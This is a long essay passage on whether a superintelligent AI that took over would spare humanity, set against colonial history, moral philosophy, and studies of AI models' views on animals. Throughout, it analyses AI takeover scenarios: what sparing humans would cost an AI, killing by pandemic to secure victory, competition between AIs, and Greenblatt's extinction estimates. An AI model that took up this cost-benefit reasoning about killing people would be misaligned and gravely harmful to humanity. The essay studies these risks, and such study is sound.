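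The estimate of how much institutions affect income is therefore uncertain. The claim that deadly climates discouraged settlers is much better supported, because it also rests on direct records of what governments and colonists decided. This claim improves on Wolfe's rule by partly explaining what the stronger party wanted. Britain wanted land in Australia and trade in West Africa partly because its people could live in Australia but not in West Africa.

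But a good outcome in this study is not necessarily good for the weaker party. Australia and the United States are rich today, and most of their people descend from the settlers or from later immigrants. Places where Europeans could not settle tend to be poorer, but their original populations usually kept the land.

### Which countries kept their independence

Europeans left some countries alone or failed to conquer them. Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman (2016) found in *Who was colonized and when?* that non-European societies with longer histories of farming and statehood, and with more advanced technology in 1500, were less likely to become Western European colonies.

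A working-paper version, *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization* (Ertan, Putterman and Fiszbein, 2012), describes data on 111 countries, of which 92 had been colonies and 19 had not. For each country it records the centuries since people took up farming, the history of states there, and whether its people had technologies such as writing, ploughs, firearms and steel in 1500. It also includes the sailing distance from Europe, any distance overland, latitude and the local threat of malaria. A logit model then converts a weighted sum of these measures, $z$, into a probability of colonisation:

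$$\Pr(\text{colony})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

*Who Was Colonized and When?* concludes that its full set of measures explains more than half of the variation in which countries became colonies. On their own, the measures of early development explain about a quarter of the variation, and distance, latitude and malaria explain about half. These shares can't be added together because the two groups overlap. The effects of geography and disease depend more on which countries are in the sample than the effect of early development does.

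The study's biggest weakness is that it counts only Western European overseas rule as colonisation. Its 19 "never colonised" countries include seven that belonged to the Russian empire and then the Soviet Union, and two, South Korea and Taiwan, that Japan ruled for decades. A different stronger power therefore took over almost half of the countries the study treats as successes. Ertan and colleagues report similar results without the former Soviet countries, so their finding about Western Europe probably holds, but it doesn't extend to keeping independence in general.

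It is also unclear why early development helped. The study emphasises armies, states and technology. But societies with a long history of farming, cities and trade across Eurasia had also lived with smallpox and measles for centuries, so European contact did not kill most of their people. The study controls for malaria, which mostly protected natives from Europeans, but not for the diseases that Europeans brought. Japan had both a strong state and a population already exposed to smallpox, and the data can't easily show which mattered more.

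### Allies, rivals, laws and time

Cortés could not have taken Tenochtitlan without the Tlaxcalans, which doesn't fit Wolfe's rule, because the rule treats each side as having one will. The Tlaxcalans were a weaker party too, but they did better than most, keeping their own government under the Crown for about three centuries in return for their help. Some Māori groups also fought for the British, often to settle scores with old enemies or protect their own land. Japan's leaders were more careful. During the conflict of 1868, the French minister offered the last shogun help against his opponents, and the shogun refused.

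Rivalry among strong states could protect a weak one. In 1896 Britain and France agreed to leave the heart of Siam, now Thailand, independent between British-ruled Burma and French-ruled Indochina. Siam had already lost much of its outlying territory to France. Rivalry could also speed up conquest. European governments rushed to claim parts of Africa in the 1880s partly because they feared that others would get there first, and Britain annexed New Zealand partly because it was concerned about French plans.

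Governments often passed laws to protect native peoples, but settlers often ignored these laws. In 1512 Spain limited the work that colonists could demand from its native subjects, and in 1542 it banned their enslavement. Colonists in Peru rebelled against the 1542 laws and killed the viceroy who tried to enforce them, and the Crown withdrew some of the provisions. Portugal abolished indigenous slavery in the Amazon in 1755, yet *Afro-Indigenous Cosmographies of Mobility* describes illegal slave raids there throughout the nineteenth century. In 1830 the British minister responsible for the colonies warned that the extinction of the Tasmanians would leave an "indelible stain" on his government, but he was several months away by ship and his warning did little to restrain armed shepherds.

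A law that gives a people little protection at first can still help them later, if they survive to make claims under it. A New Zealand judge dismissed the Treaty of Waitangi as worthless in 1877, and for about a century it gave Māori little protection. In the 1970s, after Māori protests, parliament set up the Waitangi Tribunal to investigate breaches of the treaty, and governments have since returned some land and paid compensation.

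Time probably mattered as much as any of these. The Aztecs learned quickly, and during the siege they fixed captured Spanish swords to long poles to use against horses. But they had only about two years between Cortés's landing and the fall of their city. Māori had seventy years between Captain Cook's first visit and the treaty, long enough to acquire muskets, new crops and widespread literacy. Japan had only fifteen years between the arrival of the American ships and its change of government, but it already had the tax collectors, schools and skilled metalworkers to put foreign knowledge to use.

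Weaker societies also needed someone willing to sell them the means of catching up. Māori bought muskets from traders who wanted flax and potatoes, and Japan hired engineers and bought warships from countries competing for its business. When Ethiopia defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896, many Ethiopian soldiers carried modern European rifles, some of which Italy had supplied when it still hoped to make Ethiopia a dependent ally.

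## Whether slight concern would be enough to spare the weaker species

A stronger party has slight concern for a weaker one if it places a very small value on the weaker one's survival as an end in itself. That might be enough to spare the weaker party if the stronger one would give up little by doing so. Tasmania's colonists could have spared its people only by giving up much of the grassland they had come for. A superintelligence that could use the rest of the solar system would lose far less by sparing humanity.

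### The price of Earth's sunlight

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, put a number on the cost. He imagines a superintelligence that encloses the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors that captures all of a star's light. The Earth would freeze unless the builder left a gap for it. If $r$ is the Earth's radius and $d$ its distance from the Sun, both in metres, the gap would let through this share of the Sun's light:

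$$\frac{\pi r^2}{4\pi d^2}=\left(\frac{6.4\times10^{6}}{2\times 1.5\times10^{11}}\right)^2\approx 4.5\times10^{-10}$$

That is about 4.5 parts in ten billion. The same share of the \$170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is \$77, and Arnault doesn't give \$77 to everyone who wants it.

Yudkowsky is answering people who, like Tipler, expect the abundance of resources elsewhere to protect the Earth. An agent with no interest in the Earth has no reason to give up even a tiny amount of resources to spare it. Even if the billionaire Bernard Arnault spent his whole fortune on random things at \$77 each, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion purchases, so he would be very unlikely to buy any particular thing.

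He adds that an AI that did want humans to live wouldn't need a big solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, or roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing food takes much more, but that sunlight would still be more than enough.

Several readers objected to Yudkowsky's analogy. Arnault does give to charity, and one reader estimated his donations at around \$100 million, over a million times the sum in the analogy. Another pointed out that humans would be asking to keep something they already have, which is easier to grant than a gift. Another reader, who sided with Yudkowsky, wrote a satire in which a future AI refuses to spare Earth because all the earlier AI models would then want an Earth too. But letting sunlight through to a thousand Earths would still take less than half a millionth of the Sun's light.

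These objections do not refute Yudkowsky's narrow point, since Arnault donates to causes he cares about. The example also suggests that little concern would be enough, because someone who gives away even a thousandth of his fortune could easily afford a cause that costs less than a billionth of it, if he cared about that cause at all.

### The cost of waiting

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had already made this argument in a comment on Soares (2023), *But why would the AI kill us?*. Soares had explained why an AI with no concern for humans would kill them for resources. Christiano thought this left out the more important question of whether the AI would care a tiny amount, either for human survival or against it. He guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a trillion to one part in a billion, so even a faint preference would decide whether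 it killed them.

He pointed out that people collectively give up more than a trillionth of humanity's yearly income, about \$100, for things they barely care about, such as protecting strangers, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

In these estimates, an AI that spared humanity would lose more from delay than from leaving Earth its sunlight. The light that falls on one planet is negligible to an AI that could eventually use billions of galaxies. But the fastest possible industrial growth on Earth would wreck the climate or even boil the oceans, so an AI that wanted to keep people alive would have to slow down a little. Because the universe is expanding, some distant galaxies would pass permanently out of reach during the delay.

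Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, estimated in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that keeping humans physically alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI would therefore lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. By a rough calculation, if the reachable galaxies moved out of reach at a steady rate over ten billion years, a month's delay would lose about one part in 120 billion.

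The delay could be short. Greenblatt suggested in discussion that the AI could grow at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, pause to move people into them, and then resume growing.

The fate of humans would depend on what share of its resources the AI was willing to use for them. Greenblatt thinks that preserving the Earth's environment would take the largest share, though probably still under a billionth. Keeping people in shelters while industry destroyed the biosphere would take less. Scanning their brains and running them as uploads might take about a trillionth. A very slightly concerned AI might therefore save people but not their planet, or save only their minds.

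### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction, and that about half of the people now alive would die on average. He defines a takeover as AI systems seizing effectively all power while acting egregiously against their developers' intentions and not under any other human group's control. He excludes cases in which AI systems gain this power through deals with humans that the systems largely honour.

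He begins with deaths from industrial expansion. He thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because it cared about them or because someone else rewarded it for doing so. He puts the chance that such a motive would fail to save them at about 20%. Multiplying 85% by the remaining 80% gives roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough.

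He also thinks there is perhaps a 30% chance that the AI would care enough to devote more than a thousandth of its resources to sparing humanity, which would overcome most of the obstacles. The AI also might not want to expand quickly. After adjusting for both possibilities, he estimates a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He then considers two other causes of death.

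| Cause | Chance of mass death | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| A positive wish to kill people or change them drastically | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | No separate figure, but 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%, or about a quarter. In the other three-quarters of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. The expected share of deaths is therefore

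$$0.25+0.75\times0.35\approx0.51 .$$

This average covers outcomes ranging from almost no deaths to the death of everyone. The estimates also don't include the probability of a takeover. If that probability were 20%, the overall chance of extinction from this cause would be 5%.

Greenblatt's definition of death includes changing people without their informed consent in ways that they would consider as bad as death, or that turn them into extremely different people. Rewiring everyone's brain to approve of the AI would count. Uploading people also counts unless they consent or would be fine with it on reflection. Someone who thinks that every upload kills the original would need a higher estimate.

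He counts humanity as extinct if the takeover causes every human to be dead in this sense within 300 years. He still counts it as extinction if the AI later creates new humans unconnected to the present ones, but not if people make an informed choice to stop existing or to become something no longer human.

These are personal guesses, and Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. The result is especially sensitive to the 85% chance that an AI would have even a small motive to spare humans. One reader who accepted most of the reasoning put that chance at 10–15% at most. If that reader is right and the other estimates stay roughly the same, expansion would kill most people in nearly nine takeovers out of ten, compared with one in four on Greenblatt's figures.

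Greenblatt doesn't think the difference should change what people do now. Even if everyone survived a takeover, humans would have lost control of their future, and he expects that future to be much worse as a result. Christiano thinks the chance of billions of deaths is unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%.

### Caring slightly and spending nothing

An AI that cares slightly about humans wouldn't necessarily give them even a small share of its resources. The reader who doubted the 85% gives the example of an AI that gets 1,000 units of value from each star it uses for its own purposes and 10 units from each star it gives to humans. Although it values human flourishing, it would give humans no stars rather than 1% of them, because it would lose 990 units on each one.

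An agent divides its resources among several goals only if each extra unit it puts towards its favourite goal is worth less than the last. Most people, for example, soon tire of their favourite food and buy something else. An AI that valued each extra star used for its favourite goal as much as the first would have no such reason to use any for its second-favourite goal.

The same AI also loses 1 unit for each human it kills. If it killed 8 billion people, it would lose 8 billion units, as much as it could get from 8 million stars. It would therefore give up as many as 8 million stars to avoid killing them, but it would give them no stars beyond what they needed to live.

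The AI wishes for more human flourishing, but for every star there is another use it prefers. Its objection to killing existing people is different because it concerns those particular people, so creating other beings, however happy or numerous, can't satisfy it. The objection is also limited in scope, since it covers only 8 billion people. An AI that only wanted as many happy humans as possible might, like a universalist alien, get rid of the present ones to make room for a version that needed less food and space.

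The delay reduces the total number of stars the AI could ever reach. Eight million stars seems like a lot to the reader because the solar system contains only one, but suppose the AI could eventually reach a billion galaxies with a hundred billion stars each.

| Share of all reachable stars lost by sparing humans | Stars lost | Value of those stars to the AI | Loss from killing everyone | Decision |
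|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 100 billion | 100 trillion | 8 billion | Kill |
| 1 in a trillion | 100 million | 100 billion | 8 billion | Kill |
| 1 in 100 trillion | 1 million | 1 billion | 8 billion | Spare |

So this AI would kill everyone at the costs that Christiano and Greenblatt consider tiny. Let $W$ be the total value it would lose by killing humanity, $f$ the share of resources that sparing costs, $N$ the number of stars it can reach and $v$ the value of each. It spares humans only if

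$$W>fNv .$$

If $W$ is fixed, the AI becomes less likely to spare humans the richer it expects to be.

Greenblatt instead uses "slight concern" to mean that the AI would give up some small share $w$ of its resources, however large the total. Then $W=wNv$, so $N$ and $v$ cancel and the condition becomes $w>f$. An AI willing to devote a millionth of its resources to human survival would easily meet this condition if survival required only a billionth.

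He accepts that some possible AIs wouldn't care in this way. An AI that cared only about how matter ended up would have no reason to favour the humans who happened to be using some of it. But he thinks concern that keeps pace with wealth is fairly natural. He suggests that even people who mostly judge actions by their total consequences probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get one more galaxy.

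Most people would probably say they would spare a population rather than take a galaxy, but nobody has ever faced that choice, so their answer is weak evidence of what they would do. Many would also refuse because they think killing is wrong whatever they might gain, which is different from setting aside a fixed share of their wealth. The dispute is therefore about more than how little an AI would give up by sparing humans. An AI could sincerely prefer that humans survive and still consider a billionth of the universe too much to give up.

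The AI might also care about something other than existing humans. Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he expects such an AI to build an improved imitation of them, which he would count as killing the originals. He compares this to people who want to preserve nature but would also remove the suffering of wild animals, and might end up with something quite unlike nature.

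Christiano replied that ordinary kindness involves responding to what the recipient wants. People who try to help an animal and find that it hates the help usually try something else. An AI that could talk to humans would easily learn that they didn't want to die. But it would have to care about what they wanted, not merely about having human-like things around.

### What could defeat slight concern

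Even an AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources might not save anyone, because saving people could require giving up much more. For example, an impatient AI that valued everything 5% less for each year it had to wait would lose about 0.4% of the total value of its future if saving people delayed it by a month, which is four million times more than a billionth.

An impatient AI would have less reason to take over, though, especially if doing so would take years. Greenblatt thinks it would also be more willing to accept a deal from humans that benefited it sooner.

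Competition could make an AI give up much more to protect people. Suppose two equally strong AIs each double their industry every month, and one pauses for a month to protect people. Its rival then has twice as much industry. If they divide the future in proportion to their industry, the AI that paused gets a third instead of half. Both could pause together and lose almost nothing, but only if each could trust or check the other.

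Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares expects little such conflict because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. If he is right, competition would be less of a danger, but humanity's fate would depend on that one AI's values.

Competition might also remove concern from AIs altogether, if those that cared only about winning left more successors. But slight concern could survive, because an AI that wanted to help humans eventually could compete just as ruthlessly until it was secure, though the humans might be dead by then.

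The methods an AI uses to take over could kill people before it had any chance to be generous. If a pandemic raised its chance of success from 98% to 99%, forgoing the pandemic would reduce its expected gain by about 1%. A weaker AI is more dangerous in one respect, because it would rely more on mass killing to win. Failed attempts by other AIs could also kill many people. But an AI that needed human allies for a while might do better by killing few people.

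| Situation | What sparing humans costs, as a share of what the AI would otherwise get |
|---|---|
| A patient AI without rivals delays by a month | Under 1 in a billion |
| An AI that discounts the future by 5% a year delays by a month | About 0.4% |
| An AI forgoes a pandemic that would raise its chance of winning from 98% to 99% | About 1% |
| An AI pauses for a month while an equal rival doubles its industry | About 33% |

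Except for the first row, the numbers come from invented cases, but they show that sparing humans could require a much larger sacrifice than an AI with only slight concern for them would make. An AI would have to care about humans a great deal to give up a third of its future for them.

A superior intelligence could neglect a weaker species even if sparing it took few resources. Many people would gladly pay a cent to save a rare beetle, but almost nobody does, because finding out how would take more effort than the beetle is worth to them. Greenblatt notes that human organisations are very bad at acting on small priorities unrelated to the rest of their work, even when these take few resources. He thinks an AI in charge of a vast industrial expansion could have the same problem but probably wouldn't. Humans, unlike the beetle, could also remind the AI that they exist.

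### Payment from aliens and from other worlds

An AI with no concern for humans might still spare them if somebody else made it worthwhile. In discussion, Greenblatt guessed that such trade accounted for perhaps 60% of his optimism about small motives, and that the other 40% came from the AI's own concern for humans.

In the simplest case, the AI expects to meet aliens. Some of them might want humans to exist and be willing to pay for them, so the AI might keep humans in case a buyer appears. Aliens might also be reluctant to deal with an AI that had killed its own makers. A few commenters on Yudkowsky's essay make this case, but others reply that the aliens might see humans as too weak to count as partners, so killing them wouldn't look like a betrayal.

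Soares accepts that an AI might plausibly save people's brain states and sell them to aliens. But a buyer might accept a recording, and then the AI could let the living humans die. The aliens could run the recordings a billion years later, in a zoo or in some altered form. Soares thinks most people who ask why an AI would kill them aren't asking about this, and he doesn't see it as much reason for hope.

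A stranger possibility is acausal trade, in which two agents who can never communicate each do something for the other because each predicts that the other will do the same. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, humans may have kept control of their AIs in other branches of the universe. Those humans could use some of their resources for what the AI in this branch wants, on condition that it spares the humans here. The AI can't see whether they do this, but it may be able to predict it.

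Whether humans in the branches that go well could offer enough depends on how common those branches are. Suppose humans keep control in 1% of branches and spend a millionth of their resources on rescuing people in the other 99%. If all branches have equal resources, each AI can expect to receive about a hundred-millionth of what it controls, which is ten times the billionth it would use to spare humans. If humans keep control in only one branch in a million, the offer falls to about a trillionth, which is too little. The reader who doubted Greenblatt's 85% expects successful branches to be roughly this rare, and gives the idea about a 1% chance of saving anyone.

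Christiano also mentions a related idea called evidential cooperation in large worlds. In a big enough universe, many agents probably reason in similar ways, so an agent can treat its own decision as evidence about theirs. If it does a little for what the others value, it can expect them to be doing the same for what it values. Christiano thinks this would be enough to make an AI care very slightly about anything that matters a lot to evolved civilisations. Soares says the idea has looked like mumbo-jumbo whenever he has examined it closely.

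In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares rejects the suggestion that an AI would leave humanity a few stars because sophisticated agents keep their bargains. He argues that an AI has reason to keep a bargain with its makers only if their decision to release it depended on whether it would. If humans can't tell an honest AI from a dishonest one, they would release either as readily, so the AI gains nothing by being honest. Soares allows that other civilisations might trade for human survival, but they would have to offer something the AI wants, and they could use the same resources for countless other things. He doubts that enough of them would care about humans in particular.

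This is a good objection to the idea that humans could bargain for themselves. It is weaker against the idea that others could rescue them, because a rescue may take so few resources that only a few generous civilisations would need to be interested.

### Fear of being in a simulation

An AI might also spare humans because it suspects that it has only taken over a simulation. In 2007 Rolf Nelson publicly promised that if people succeeded in building a friendly AI, it would simulate the unfriendly AIs that others might have built, and switch off any that destroyed the simulated humanity. An unfriendly AI that had just taken over the real world then couldn't be sure that it wasn't in one of these simulations.

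Turchin (2021) developed the idea in *Message to Any Future AI*, which he wrote for AIs to read. He expects an AI that wants to improve itself to read whatever humans have published about AI, and he offers it around 40 arguments for letting humanity live. He calculates that human atoms would be worth less than a billionth of the AI's resources, so it would lose almost nothing by not using them.

Let $q$ be the probability that the AI is in a test, $g$ the reward for passing and $f$ the cost of sparing humans if the world is real. If $g$ and $f$ are both shares of what the AI could gain in the real world, it does better by sparing humans if

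$$qg>(1-q)f .$$

If the AI thinks there is a 1% chance of a test with a reward of one part in a million for sparing humans, its expected reward is one part in a hundred million. If sparing humans means giving up one part in a billion, the expected reward is about ten times the loss.

Turchin goes further and asks the AI to use a millionth of its resources to imitate a benevolent AI. For an AI that controlled a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, that would be 100,000 stars, far more than survival requires.

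Turchin recognises that his reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is so great. An AI might ignore all small chances of large rewards, since otherwise anyone could manipulate it by making extravagant promises. He replies that the chance of being in a simulation may not be small, and could be above 50%.

The other standard objection to Pascal's wager is that the possible rewards may cancel out, since one simulator might reward an AI for sparing humans and another might reward it for killing them. Turchin answers that killing humanity is irreversible, so an AI that waits keeps both options open. This answer works well for an AI that has nothing to fear from humans and isn't in a hurry, but less well for one that has a rival or thinks humans might build another superintelligence while it waits.

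The simulators would also have to care about the fate of humans, and the AI would have to believe that they did. Turchin notes that an AI might doubt that Nelson would ever have a friendly AI to carry out his promise, and tries to make the threat work without one. He thinks publishing the message improves humanity's chances of survival by something like 1%.

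## Whether more intelligent beings care more about weaker ones

Turchin's message offers reasons that could sway even an AI that cared only about its own goals. A weaker species would be safer if the stronger party felt bound to treat it well. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined a species that lived among humans and could reason, but was too weak in body and mind to resist or retaliate. He thought humans would have a duty to treat these creatures gently, but would not be "under any restraint of justice" towards them. The creatures would have no rights or property and would have to give up whatever humans wanted, so only human kindness would protect them.

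Hume thought this because he believed justice exists only where it is useful. If everyone cared about strangers as much as about themselves, nobody would need promises or fences. After a shipwreck, nobody blames a survivor for grabbing whatever will keep him afloat, whoever owns it. In ordinary life, people follow rules of property because this leaves everyone better off than fighting over things would. But those who can take what they want without ever suffering for it gain nothing from such rules.

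Hume adds that humans are plainly in this position towards animals. He also writes that Europeans' great superiority tempted them to imagine themselves in the same position towards American Indians, and that they gave up "even" humanity in how they treated them. This is a serious problem for Hume's creatures, because the only protection he allowed them was a duty of humanity.

Immanuel Kant held in *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that any being able to reason about how it should act is an end in itself, and that others must never treat it merely as a means, regardless of its strength. Hume's creatures can reason, so a Kantian would reply that robbing them is as unjust as robbing a paralysed man who has no friends to avenge him. Kant meant this rule to apply to all rational beings, so it would also bind aliens.

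The reply doesn't help beings that can't reason in this way. Kant thought people had no direct duties to animals, and objected to cruelty mainly because it makes people harsher towards one another. *Artificial Persons* (2026), which follows the American philosopher John Rawls, similarly bases the status of persons on their capacities as moral agents instead of on what they share with animals. Humans have these capacities, but a superior intelligence might decide that status requires a higher capacity that humans lack.

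### The argument from moral truth

Hume and Kant disagreed about what the strong owe the weak, but that doesn't settle what a more intelligent being would do. It might behave better than humans because it understood morality better. This argument requires that there are moral truths that better reasoners are more likely to discover, and that those who discover them act on them.

A more intelligent being can discover objective moral truths only if they exist. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of academic philosophers, 62% accepted or leaned towards the view that they do, and 26% towards the view that they don't. In an appendix to the *Enquiry*, Hume argues that reason deals only with facts and relations, and that neither can make an act wrong. A young tree that overshadows and kills its parent stands in the same relation to it as the emperor Nero did to the mother he murdered, but nobody blames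 the tree. Hume concludes that wrongness depends on the feelings of those who consider the act. If he is right, an alien with different feelings could know everything about a murder and not disapprove.

Hume's tree is a weaker example than he thought, because a tree doesn't know what it is doing. Someone who believes in moral truths can count knowledge and intention among the facts that make an act wrong.

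Bostrom argues that even if there are moral truths, a brilliant planner might lack whatever is needed to grasp them. Those truths might also justify harming weaker species. If universalist aliens would be right to replace humanity with something better, a species that understood ethics better would be more likely to replace us.

Today's AI systems are some evidence that skill at moral reasoning grows with general ability. According to *Artificial Persons*, the leading language models could comfortably pass a graduate exam on the main moral theories, and they judge new cases more consistently than typical people do when the wording changes. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. A model that can argue well for any of them may not have found the right one.

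The motivation step can fail even if the discovery step succeeds. Hume held that reason "is no motive to action". A man may say that he exercises to stay healthy, and that he wants to stay healthy because illness is painful, but he can't give a further reason for hating pain. Reasoning can show him how to avoid pain, but it doesn't make him want to avoid it. Hume also contrasts Nero with Oedipus, who killed his father without knowing who he was. Nero knew whom he was killing, so more knowledge would not have stopped him.

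Kant disagreed because he thought recognising a duty could be enough to motivate a rational being to act on it. A more cautious view is that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong has some motive to avoid it, though other motives may be stronger.

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested a related question in a survey of American professors published in 2014. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 60% said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Their behaviour differed much less. At their last evening meal, 37% of the ethicists and 45% of the professors outside philosophy had eaten mammal meat.

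Someone who thinks both steps have a 70% chance of holding, and the truths have a 70% chance of favouring the weak, should give the whole argument about a 34% chance of being right. The argument offers a weaker species some hope, but the species would be unwise to rely on it.

### The argument from survival

Baum and colleagues offer a different argument, which doesn't require any moral truths. They suggest that uncooperative civilisations may tend to destroy themselves because refusing to cooperate is risky. A civilisation that has lasted long enough to explore the galaxy may therefore have had to give up aggression to survive. They also mention that evolution might inevitably make intelligent species cooperative, but note that other writers expect it to take a less desirable course.

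Even a small difference in risk would matter over a long time. Let $A_t$ and $P_t$ be the numbers of aggressive and peaceful civilisations of age $t$ that still survive, and let $\delta$ be the extra yearly risk that aggression brings. Then

$$\frac{A_t}{P_t}=\frac{A_0}{P_0}\,e^{-\delta t} .$$

If violent civilisations have an extra 0.1% chance of dying out each year, the ratio of violent to peaceful ones falls by a factor of about 22,000 in 10,000 years. Almost any civilisation that old would be peaceful, even if peaceful ones were rare to begin with.

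But peace among equals doesn't imply kindness to the weak. A civilisation can destroy itself by fighting enemies that can retaliate, or through a civil war with terrible weapons. It runs no such risk by mistreating Hume's creatures, which can't hit back. The next table divides civilisations by how they treat equals and how they treat the weak, using invented starting shares.

| Conduct | Share at the start | Extra yearly risk | Share of survivors after 10,000 years |
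|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive towards everyone | 90% | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| Peaceful with equals but ruthless with the weak | 9% | None | 90% |
| Peaceful with everyone | 1% | None | 10% |

Selection removes nearly all the civilisations that attack everyone, but ruthless ones outnumber kind ones nine to one, as they did at the start. Between 1871 and 1914, Europe's great powers behaved like the civilisations in the middle row. They fought no wars against one another and took over most of Africa.

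A defender of the argument could reply that civilisations can't keep the two kinds of conduct apart for long. Soldiers who get used to brutality abroad may bring it home, and a society that learns to restrain itself with equals may come to value restraint in general. This is possible, but the strength of the reply depends heavily on how often it happens, which nobody knows. Aggression may also stop being dangerous to a civilisation that has defeated all its rivals. And the argument offers no reassurance about a newly built AI, because such an AI would not have had to survive anything.

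### How humans treat animals

Humans are far more intelligent than other animals, and are the only species that sets up reserves for others. The United Nations Environment Programme's *State of Finance for Nature* (2023) estimated that governments and businesses spent about \$200 billion in 2022 on protecting, restoring and sustainably managing nature. That is roughly 0.2% of the world's economic output, a far larger share than the billionth that might be enough to spare humanity. But the report also estimated that almost \$7 trillion a year goes to subsidies and investments that directly harm nature. Much of the \$200 billion also benefits people, for instance by preventing floods or keeping water clean.

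Protection often works. Friederike Bolam and colleagues estimated in 2020 that conservation had prevented between 28 and 48 extinctions of bird and mammal species since 1993, while about 15 others died out. The number of adult Iberian lynxes rose from 62 in 2001 to 648 in 2022. In October 2025 the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the main list of threatened species, moved the green turtle from "endangered" to "least concern", after people had spent decades protecting nesting beaches and reducing the trade in turtles and their eggs. In the same update, it declared the slender-billed curlew, a wading bird, extinct.

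Farming is on a far larger scale. People slaughter more than 70 billion farmed land animals a year, often after a small part of their natural lifespan, and kill more than 100 billion farmed fish. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) takes these figures from earlier studies. Together, they amount to more than 20 animals a year for every human. Most of the land animals are chickens, which are in no danger of extinction.

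These facts conflict less than they seem to. Conservation mainly aims to protect species, not individual animals. People have also been most generous to animals when it required little sacrifice. Most people never wanted to eat lynx, for example, but many would have to change their daily diet to spare chickens.

### Whether concern has widened

The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that reasoning makes concern spread. In his account, evolution gave humans a limited altruism towards relatives and those who return favours. But people who live in groups have to justify their conduct to one another, and "because it benefits me" doesn't persuade anyone else. They have to give reasons that apply to everybody, and then find it hard to explain why those reasons should stop at their own tribe or species. Singer compares reason to an escalator because people who step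 onto it may end up going further than they intended.

Hume also thought that the bounds of justice had grown from families to larger societies and then to dealings between societies, but in his account they grow because people discover how useful it is to deal fairly with more distant people. Animals are a good way to compare the two accounts because they can neither return favours nor retaliate, so only Singer's process could extend to them.

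Laws have changed in Singer's direction. In 1822 the British parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle. The European Union banned barren cages for laying hens from 2012, and in 2022 Britain formally recognised octopuses, crabs and lobsters as sentient. Yet the world produces about five times as much meat as in 1961, while its population has less than tripled. The average person today probably has more sympathy for animals than their grandparents did, but also pays for more of them to be killed.

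Critics doubt that the moral circle steadily expands. In *The Narrowing Circle*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that people see steady progress because they count only the groups that modern societies have added. Earlier societies devoted great effort to gods, sacred animals and the wishes of dead ancestors, most of which modern people ignore. Loss of belief may explain why people stopped caring about gods, but it explains the neglect of ancestors and sacred animals less well. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) that people become more inclusive when they are safe and prosperous, and that this change can reverse when they feel threatened.

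Catharine Gale and colleagues also found a little direct evidence about intelligence in a 2007 study of about 8,000 British people who had taken an IQ test at age ten. Those who called themselves vegetarians at thirty had scored around five points higher on average than the others, and education and social class explained only part of the difference. But people avoid meat for many reasons, including health, and a third of these vegetarians ate chicken or fish. Any difference in intelligence among these people is also tiny compared with the gap between humans and a superintelligence.

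The record supports both optimism and pessimism because the same growth in knowledge and wealth gave people more reasons to care about animals and more ways to use them. The most intelligent species on Earth is the only one that tries to save weaker species from extinction, and its concern has spread to animals that can offer nothing in return, but it also causes more animal suffering than any other. Human brains have hardly changed since 1822, so greater innate intelligence can't explain the new animal protection laws. A superior intelligence might go much further if argument and learning led to those laws, but its conduct would depend more on its circumstances if wealth and safety did.

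### What AI models say about animals

Researchers can also study this question in AI models, by comparing systems of different ability and changing how they reason. Jotautaitė and colleagues tested 17 models on 1,003 statements that treat animals as less important because of their species, such as a remark about how durable a pair of buffalo-hide boots is. On average, the models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong. They labelled the use of animals for fur as wrong more often than their use for meat, a pattern also found in Western societies.

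More capable models did not consistently condemn more of the statements. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet judged 30%, 19% and 21% of them wrong, and the rate fell with each new version of Google's Gemini. This counts against the idea that concern for weaker beings automatically comes with intelligence, although the models are close in ability compared with the gap between a superior intelligence and a weaker species.

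In the same study, seven models chose whom to rescue. When one sinking boat held a human and another held dogs or pigs, they nearly always saved the human, even over a hundred animals. Human adults favoured humans less strongly, and children much less. But in a scenario where a human and a chimpanzee with equal mental abilities were dying of the same disease, the models were indifferent between them. When the chimpanzee had greater mental abilities, five of the seven models preferred to save it. People who had answered the same questions favoured the human in every case.

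Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models may care more about mental ability than species. This might favor clever chimpanzees, but it would put humans at a disadvantage if a superintelligence reasoned the same way. The result may be fragile because the question itself drew attention to mental ability.

### What AI models do

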